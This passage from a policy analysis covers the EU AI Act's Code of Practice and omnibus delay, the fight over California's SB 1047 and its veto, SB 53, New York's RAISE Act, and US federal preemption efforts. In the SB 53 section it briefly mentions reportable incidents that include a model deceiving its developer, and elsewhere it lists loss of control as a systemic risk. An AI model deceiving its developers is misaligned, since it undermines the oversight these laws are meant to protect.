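Separate workshops made practical sense because developers know best which tests are feasible, but relying on their knowledge also risks information capture. Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the Commission's consultants. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while helping to run the process. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Observatory and another group prepared a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants mainly organised meetings and summarised comments,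 though this work could still affect what the drafters read.

The dispute that matters most to the camps' relationship was over which risks developers must always assess. The second draft separated systemic risks, such as nuclear dangers and loss of human oversight, from "additional" risks that developers would only consider. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the third draft did so. A group of current and former MEPs called the narrowing of the law "dangerous" and "undemocratic" in a letter reported by ANSA (2025).

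The shared wording shows that the two companies coordinated, but it is less certain that they caused the change. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a systemic risk must result from the special capabilities of the most advanced models. Small models can discriminate too, so a drafter who read the law that way could have made the same change without any lobbying. The Center thought that reading was wrong because the Act mentions discrimination and privacy among its examples of risk.

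The final Code lists four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of the four are standard concerns of risk-focused groups. Discrimination was taken off the list while loss of control stayed on it, which is better evidence than anything in the record of American laws for the complaint that attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms. But the known requests to move discrimination off the list came from Google and Microsoft, not from risk-focused groups. Risto Uuk, the Future of Life Institute's head of EU policy, sided with the Observatory and said the Commission's approach was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech".

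The Trump administration thought the Code was too strict and urged the Commission to drop it, but the Commission approved it in August 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*, and Meta refused.

### The omnibus

Companies also wanted the Commission to postpone other parts of the Act. It refused in July 2025, as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported. But that November it proposed a delay as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws.

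The best argument for delay was that the technical standards were missing. The Act describes the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, and the standards are supposed to turn them into specific procedures and tests. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to have complied. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August, and had published only one of the official standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A company can comply without a standard, but it has to guess what regulators will accept.

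Critics answered that industry had a large part in writing the late standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that civil society made up only 9% of the members of the committee responsible for them. This means that companies can influence what compliance requires long after legislators have voted. It doesn't show that companies delayed the work on purpose, and the shortage of standards was real regardless of who caused it.

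Talks on the omnibus failed in April 2026 because the Parliament and the governments disagreed about AI inside products such as toys and medical devices. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

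| Rules | Current date of application |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

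The delay therefore mainly affected the parts of the Act that groups focused on present harms cared about most, such as the rules for hiring software. The rules for the most advanced models stayed on schedule.

The 2026 debate also split more along party lines than the one in 2023, when Voss had sided with MEPs from the left and centre against the three governments. In June 2026, right-wing and liberal groups said the omnibus did not simplify enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", according to Agence Europe. Most MEPs still voted for the compromise.

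In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and the omnibus mostly cosmetic, because the omnibus gave companies more time without removing the burden. The new dates are also fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards bodies are still late in December 2027, companies will have the same argument for another delay.

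## What happened in the fight over California's SB 1047?

In February 2024, two months after EU negotiators agreed to regulate AI models as well as their uses, Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would also have regulated models. It covered only catastrophic harms from the most expensive models, so it did not address biased hiring software or deepfakes. The bill mattered well beyond California because the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, as Newsom noted in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024).

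LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of SB 1047, so a claim about the bill that was true in May could be false by August. People on both sides often quoted the bill without saying which version they meant.

### What the final bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The EU's threshold for its strictest tier is ten times lower and has no cost test. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

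Early drafts set the threshold only by the number of computing operations. Wiener added the cost test because computing keeps getting cheaper, and a fixed number of operations would eventually have covered small companies. If the price of computing halved, a developer could perform twice as many operations before spending $100 million.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

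A developer had to:

1. protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a written safety protocol, all before training began;
2. test the model before releasing it, take reasonable care to add safeguards, and keep it off the market if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained;
3. hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive;
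4. report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill also protected whistleblowers, made data centres identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and created a nine-member board to oversee the thresholds. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

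### The coalitions

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Not all of them focused on AI risk, as Economic Security California Action works mainly on incomes and corporate power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the organisations that had taken a position by June. Supporters included safety research groups such as Redwood Research, as well as the Latino Community Foundation and the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said it would support the bill if legislators changed it.

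The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and CCIA, as well as associations of petrol retailers, land title companies and firms that supply roadside barricades. None of the associations in this second group was likely to train a model costing $100 million, and the California Chamber had probably called on them as its usual allies. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter of 22 August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work.

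AI experts and companies disagreed too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher, opposed it, as did Google and OpenAI. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

The American Prospect described heavy lobbying against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and Y Combinator hired a lobbyist in California for the first time. Eight of the state's Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. The magazine calculated that three of them, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received a total of $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies. This is weak evidence that money decided their position, because the total includes gifts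 from the companies' employees, many of whom live in Silicon Valley, where all three have their districts.

The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate agreed to it the next day. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly.

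Before then, legislators had changed most of the provisions that people were arguing about.

| When | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Spring | Added the $100 million test; lowered the degree of confidence that developers needed |
| June | Dropped an exemption for models that developers judged safe in advance; rewrote the shutdown duty; set a limit on how far others could fine-tune a model before taking over responsibility for it; made audits compulsory from 2028 |
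| August | Replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care"; removed the penalty of perjury; added the $10 million test; abolished a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division; brought audits forward to 2026; limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger |

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which the Washington think tank Brookings published two days before the veto, identifies four claims by opponents as the most significant misrepresentations. It is right about much of this, but it sometimes gives the bill's drafters too much credit.

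### "Developers must prove their models safe"

Critics said that a developer would have to prove or guarantee that no use of its model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech correctly called this "virtually impossible", but by the time they wrote their letter the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which under the bill's text "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

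The claim had been more plausible a few months earlier. A comparison of drafts on LegiPlex shows that an earlier version required developers to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, but only if they wanted an exemption from most of the bill's duties. Someone could fairly read that standard as close to certainty.

The Chamber of Commerce pointed out a worse problem with the exemption. Developers had to decide whether a model qualified before training it, but they couldn't test the model until it was trained. The Chamber called this a "catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models. That was an overstatement, because developers could train without the exemption if they accepted the full set of duties. But the Assembly committee agreed that the timing made no sense and removed the exemption, which left every covered developer with the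 full duties.

Andreessen Horowitz had a better complaint about "reasonable assurance". Its chief legal officer pointed out in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, that the bill explained what the phrase didn't mean but not what it did. That month it was replaced with "reasonable care", which courts have been interpreting for hundreds of years. Brookings thinks the change probably made developers' obligations less strict and more predictable. It may have been partly a response to the false claim about certainty, but it also fixed a real ambiguity.

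### "Developers could go to jail"

Y Combinator said that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required an executive to certify the company's compliance under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them.

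Perjury in California requires stating something as true while knowing it is false. An executive who sincerely underestimated a danger would not have committed perjury, and an ordinary programmer would not have signed the certificate at all. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the claim of criminal exposure a scare tactic. He was right about honest mistakes, but he also wrote that the exposure "simply does not exist in the bill", then acknowledged in the next sentence that it did exist for people who lied to the government.

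A month later, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about what perjury requires. It argued instead that executives would have to make difficult judgements about vague risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger imaginable. A certificate like that would give the state very little useful information. This was a sensible objection to the certificate's design, but a much weaker claim than that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse.

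In August legislators replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement of compliance but kept the civil penalties for lying to the government. No other change to the bill was so clearly a response to a false claim. The supporters probably gave up little, because prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury and seldom win when they do.

### "The kill switch will end open-source AI"

Developers can't recall an open-source model, so Li and others warned that requiring a shutdown switch would stop companies from publishing their models.

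The critics' objection had some merit here, and an attempt to reassure them strengthened it. Until June, the duty covered copies on computers that either the developer or a data-centre operator controlled. A second clause excluded models that people obtained under a standard licence, which would include most open-source models, but its wording was so confusing that the Chamber of Commerce understandably found it hard to interpret. Brookings describes the early versions as unambiguously limited to models that the developer controlled, which is too generous because they also referred to data-centre operators.

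The June amendment replaced all this with a short list of things that a developer must be able to shut down:

- the training of a covered model
- "a covered model"
- all "covered model derivatives controlled by a developer"

Only the last item mentioned control. The bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a lawyer could argue that the last item governed downloaded copies and that the developer had no duty to shut them down. Another could argue, as Andreessen Horowitz did, that "a covered model" meant any covered model, wherever it was.

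The Assembly committee had told open-source developers that they could "rest easy", and on 1 July Wiener wrote that the amendment had made the limit "crystal clear". He may well have intended that, but the text was unclear until August, when legislators added that the model itself must also be "controlled by a developer".

Andreessen Horowitz also made some weaker arguments about the shutdown switch. It said that companies would have to install one in every model, because they couldn't know before training whether a model would be covered. But a developer planning to spend $100 million on computing power would know that from its budget. The firm also warned that hackers could exploit a switch inside a model, although the June amendments let developers put the switch in the hardware.

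The bill would still have made it harder to publish a very dangerous model. Brookings notes that a determined person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. A developer who knew this and published a model that could help someone build a biological weapon might have failed to take reasonable care. Wiener told the investors that the bill "does nothing to stifle the power of open source model development". That can't be quite right if the bill was to have any effect on dangerous open models.

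A related problem was who should be responsible for a model after someone else changed it. The 16 May version had a serious defect, because the original developer remained responsible no matter how much another company altered the model. Legislators first transferred responsibility to anyone whose fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original model, then changed the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

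Even the second limit was very high. According to leaked figures that the Assembly committee considered roughly right, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The original developer would have had to anticipate a huge range of alterations by other people, which the committee doubted was possible.

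The $10 million test may have created the opposite problem. The California Legislature's final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy altered for $2.50 was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the duties concerning derivatives would not have applied to it. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have found a way around it.

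### "Start-ups will be covered"

Opponents regularly described SB 1047 as a burden on small companies. Li worried about "budding coders", and Andreessen Horowitz claimed that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it in any way" would be subject to the law. Andreessen Horowitz's claim was false, because the duties fell on developers, defined in the bill as those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one beyond the threshold. A start-up that adapted Meta's latest open model for its customers without crossing that threshold would have had no duties under the bill.

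Andreessen Horowitz also noted that at least three existing models had used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and predicted that the number of such models would soon triple. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. These models had used that much computing in their original training, for which the threshold was 10²⁶. To support its claim that start-ups routinely spent $100 million on training, the firm cited several that had raised more than that from investors, but raising the money does not show that they spent it on computing power for one model.

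Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", though Brookings treats this as a misreading. When the firm wrote its letter, the bill set a threshold for fine-tuning in operations but not in dollars. That threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $30 million if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, so no small company would have reached it in 2024. But the price would have fallen, which was why the bill had a cost test for the original training. The $10 million test for fine-tuning closed this gap in August.

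Wiener also overstated the protection for start-ups when he wrote that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups". The threshold depended on the cost of the model, not the size of the company, so a well-funded start-up could cross it. Other small companies might have suffered indirectly, because they would have lost access to any model their products relied on if the attorney general persuaded a court to shut it down.

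### What supporters got wrong about enforcement

Wiener's most misleading claim was that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The Assembly committee's summary of the June text lists financial penalties that didn't depend on a catastrophe, and the remedies that the text did restrict required only an imminent risk. Brookings also says that, until August, the attorney general could have sued over negligent safety practices before anyone was harmed.

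Wiener also assured the investors that companies couldn't avoid the bill by leaving the state, because it covered any developer doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such rule. The final text's definition of a developer doesn't mention California. A court might have inferred that some connection with the state was required, but Wiener presented his reading as settled.

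The August amendments brought the bill closer to what Wiener had said about lawsuits. At Anthropic's request, legislators limited the main penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The California Legislature's final text did not apply that limit to court orders to stop a violation, which it listed as a separate remedy. *Guide to SB 1047* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, also says that the attorney general could still have sought such orders before any harm. The harm that could trigger a penalty included any injury or damage to property, not just losses of $500 million. Brookings calls the limit on penalties the most significant amendment, but overstates its effect by saying that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

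Anthropic understood the bill and proposed its amendment because it wanted a different policy, not to fix a drafting error or answer a false claim. Under the original version, a developer that skipped its tests risked a large fine even if nothing went wrong. Under the amended version, it risked a court order and would be fined only if its carelessness put people in danger. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much you trust developers to test carefully without the threat of a fine, and how likely you think we are to survive the first failure.

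Anthropic came close to endorsing the bill once the concessions gave it most of what it wanted. Andreessen Horowitz kept lobbying for a veto even after the bill dropped its perjury provision and added the $10 million test. Wiener said he had repeatedly asked the firm and Y Combinator for detailed amendments and received none. If so, correcting the bill could never have won them over, though the changes may have reassured legislators who had heard their claims.

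### The polls

Both sides also told lawmakers that the public agreed with them. The American Prospect reports who commissioned the May poll and what the late August poll found.

| When | Who commissioned the poll | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 77% | Not given |
| July | AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | 65% | 25% |
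| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | 70% | Not given |
| 13–14 September | AIPI, with a critic of the bill | 62% | 25% |

Support in the Chamber's poll was 37 points lower than in the AIPI poll taken at about the same time. Public opinion can't have changed that much in a few days, and the Chamber's poll of 1,005 likely voters had a margin of error of only about three points, so most of the gap must come from how the pollsters asked their questions.

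*California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) lists the Chamber's questions in order. Respondents first heard that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, a large number for a state with about 18 million jobs. The pollster then asked how important it was for California to lead the industry. After that, he described SB 1047 as a law that would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that might drive companies away. Respondents heard nothing about safety tests or catastrophes.

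A developer could be fined tens of millions of dollars only if it had spent at least $100 million on computing power, so the description of the bill was false as well as one-sided. Rosenblatt's summary also says that voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs. None of the five published questions asked about that. The closest match is the pollster's own statement that companies might leave.

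The supporters' poll in May had the opposite bias. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) told 800 likely voters that companies would test their most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons. This described the bill's purpose fairly accurately, but it was hard to object to, and respondents heard no argument against the bill and nothing about its costs. The pollster's memo doesn't name the client, so a legislator who received it might not have known that a co-sponsor had paid for the poll. The American Prospect criticised the Chamber's wording at length but reported the 77% without giving the wording behind it. In September the Economic Security Project (2024), whose affiliate also co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a poll with almost the same description.

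AIPI campaigns for stricter regulation, but its questions were fairer. In July, respondents heard supporters' warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then opponents' claims that supporters were "fear mongering", that the bill would create needless red tape, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 71% support among Democrats, compared with 82% in the May poll, and 44% among Republicans, compared with 73%. In its May memo, AIPI had celebrated bipartisan support "at levels rarely witnessed". Much of that support may have come from Republicans who hadn't yet heard the case against the bill, although the two polls also used different samples and methods.

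AIPI wrote the questions for its September poll with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who opposed the bill. Their description mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It put the opponents' view first, saying they feared the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that support was still 62%. This is the most convincing of the six results, because a critic had the chance to remove anything he thought unfair.

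The lead was smaller when respondents heard more. After longer arguments from both sides, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After hearing which well-known people and groups were on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the opponents. The questions differed, so the figures don't show that people changed their minds about the bill, but they do suggest that a hard-fought public campaign would have produced a closer result than 62% to 25%.

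A lawmaker could reasonably have concluded from the polls that most Californians liked the idea of compulsory safety testing, even after hearing some of the objections. But the polls couldn't show whether voters cared enough to reward or punish anyone for a vote on SB 1047, and AIPI itself acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues. The polls also couldn't settle the bill's details. When Anthropic was asking for its amendments, AIPI's *Poll* reported that Californians disagreed with them, but most respondents had probably not considered when an attorney general should be able to seek penalties before they were polled.

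Two poll results that seem to conflict may both be right, because a person can prefer a national law and still want a state law while waiting for one. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought AI safety policy was best handled at the federal level, and 25% preferred the states. In the September poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government.

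### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message doesn't repeat any of the four disputed claims, and it doesn't mention jail, a kill switch, open-source models or start-ups.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill selected models by their cost and size instead of their actual risks. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He had a point about cost, because the law would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train unless the legislature lowered the $100 million threshold. The board could have approved a lower threshold for training operations, but it could not have changed the cost threshold.

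But Wiener had added that test to protect start-ups, in response to one group of critics, and it made the bill more vulnerable to the objection that Newsom eventually raised. Covering cheap models would have met that objection, but it would also have given Andreessen Horowitz much better grounds for saying that the bill threatened Little Tech.

The message also criticized SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Mistral had made a similar argument in Europe for regulating how AI is used. The criticism is a little unfair because the bill's duties applied to the model as a whole. A developer would have had to test whether its model could help someone attack the power grid, but would not have needed a separate safety assessment for a basic function such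 as suggesting recipes.

Newsom rejected two of the opponents' other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and said California might need to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he appointed a group of experts to advise on it. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a "dangerous gamble".

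Nobody outside the governor's office can know how much his stated reasons mattered compared with the lobbying or Pelosi's opposition. He had objected to judging models by their size, but in 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that also selects models by the computing power used to train them.

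## How did the fight become one over who may regulate AI?

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 required much less of developers, and some companies that had fought SB 1047 accepted it. By then, many opponents of regulation had moved the argument to Congress. Defeating bills one at a time in 50 states is slow and expensive, and a single federal law could block all of them. Congress began arguing about such a law in May 2025 and had not passed one by early December 2026.

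### From liability to disclosure

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. SB 53 lets developers decide whether to release a model, but requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law protects whistleblowers but doesn't require a shutdown switch or an outside audit.

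Suppose a model helps someone black out a city. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court whether the developer had been careless. Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask only whether the developer published what the law requires and kept its promises, which gives companies a reason to promise very little. Supporters expect publicity to limit this problem, because researchers and customers can compare companies' frameworks. Victims can still sue for negligence under ordinary law.

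New York's RAISE Act went through the same change within a single year. Andrew Gounardes, a state senator, wrote it with Alex Bores, an assemblyman whose later campaign for Congress became a target of AI election spending. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it.

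| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as signed and amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the full duties | A model costing over $100 million to train | Company revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million spent on training | Company revenue over $500 million |
| May a developer release a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe? | No | Not prohibited | No | Not prohibited |
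| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All four versions also use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The signed RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties, but it keeps the shorter reporting deadline and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The penalties in both laws are small for companies of this size. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing power for one model, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for a violation of SB 53.

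Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies comply by following the EU's Code of Practice instead, but welcomed the law after he signed it. Their change of attitude is understandable, because the law mostly required the leading developers to keep publishing safety frameworks, which they already did voluntarily. It also followed the advice of the experts Newsom had appointed after his veto, who favoured transparency.

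SB 53's revenue test removed the strongest complaint made on behalf of start-ups. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that the law made allowances for them. But he still objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI, and no amendment to the bill could have resolved that objection.

### The moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Preemption usually replaces state rules with a federal one, but Congress had no AI safety law to put in their place. The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later admitted that she hadn't known about the AI clause and would have voted against the bill because of it, which would have been enough to defeat it.

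The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass with a simple majority, provided that each clause affects federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. A state that wanted a share of the new money would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about her state's law against copying musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted such laws and child-safety laws, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety advocates thought a company could use that phrase to challenge almost any law. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium from the bill.

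The Senate voted 99 to 1 early on 1 July to remove the clause. The margin exaggerates opposition to preemption, although people often cite it as a measure. Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the clause. The vote shows that senators would not defend a ban with no federal rules behind it, but not how many would support preemption as part of a safety law.

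Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, by attaching it to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. A president can't cancel a state law this way, so the order relied on pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. The order also asked White House officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

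### The federal bills of 2026

The proposals that followed offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

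The word "development" limited states to regulating uses of AI and not models, which was the rule the acceleration-focused groups wanted. A state could presumably still stop an employer from using a biased hiring tool, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be suspended. The boundary is less clear for chatbots. A law against chatbots encouraging a child's suicide concerns use, but complying with it may require a company to change how it trains the model.

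The draft did not win over present-harms groups, although it would have kept many of the laws they cared about and so could have split the opponents of preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists unions and consumer advocates among its critics, and reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, although Trahan had helped write it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

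In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. It would require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, and would set standards for the evaluators. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on another draft, which would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The duty of care and the power to block models resemble provisions in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and provisions that Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

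None of these proposals had become law by 2 December, when *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found "no new laws, no real enforcement". The main developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. The state laws therefore remain in force unless a court or the states themselves stop them.

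### A coalition of both parties

Much of the opposition that defeated the moratorium came from state officials. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against it in May 2025. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a similar letter, and 17 Republican governors signed another, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary. Republicans had often said that states should govern themselves, and some of these governors had recently signed state AI laws.

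The other members joined for different reasons. Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups wanted to protect laws on chatbots and deepfakes. Unions such as those in the AFL-CIO, the main American federation, wanted states to be able to regulate AI at work. Risk-focused groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted rules for frontier models, and in 2025 such rules were advancing only in the states.

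Supporters of preemption also crossed party lines, though less often. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, backed a federal moratorium. In 2024 he had signed his state's law against discrimination by AI with open misgivings, and legislators later postponed its effective date from February to June 2026. Large technology companies and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted preemption. Anthropic was unusual among the leading developers in opposing the 2025 moratorium.

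Republicans kept fighting one another after the executive order. In early 2026, the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed Republican Doug Fiefia's transparency bill for frontier models. According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic has promoted bills stronger than SB 53 in Utah, Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Republicans control all of those legislatures except Massachusetts's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also says the company helped Illinois pass the strongest such law in the country.

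### Are there really a thousand state AI laws?

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't keep up with 50 different sets of rules, and they usually cite the number of bills introduced as evidence. The figure they cite rose from more than 700 in February 2025 to more than 1,000 in Trump's order that December. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks AI bills, found that 38 states adopted about 100 measures in 2025, or roughly one for every ten bills introduced and an average of fewer than three for each of those states.

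Even the smaller number overstates the burden on AI companies. It includes a New York law that makes state agencies publish information about their automated decision tools, a North Dakota law against using a robot to stalk someone, and Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits the government's power to restrict computing. Acceleration-focused groups wanted the Montana law, so it makes little sense to count it as evidence of overregulation. Totals for introduced bills can also include the same bill twice, because legislators often file it in both chambers. The RAISE Act, for example, had two bill numbers.

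Even a few laws can be expensive to comply with if they conflict. A start-up that sells hiring software may face one definition of a high-risk decision in Colorado and another in Illinois, and may need a lawyer to determine whether one audit satisfies both states. The burden on frontier developers looks lighter. New York copied most of SB 53, so a company covered by both laws can use much of the same framework and report every incident within the shorter deadline. It will still have two regulators, which may interpret the same words differently.

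The argument about compliance is therefore strongest for laws on the use of AI, which affect small companies. But the House draft of June 2026 targeted laws on the development of models. The leading laws of that kind, including SB 53, exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of their duties, so overriding them would do little to help start-ups.

### States as testing grounds

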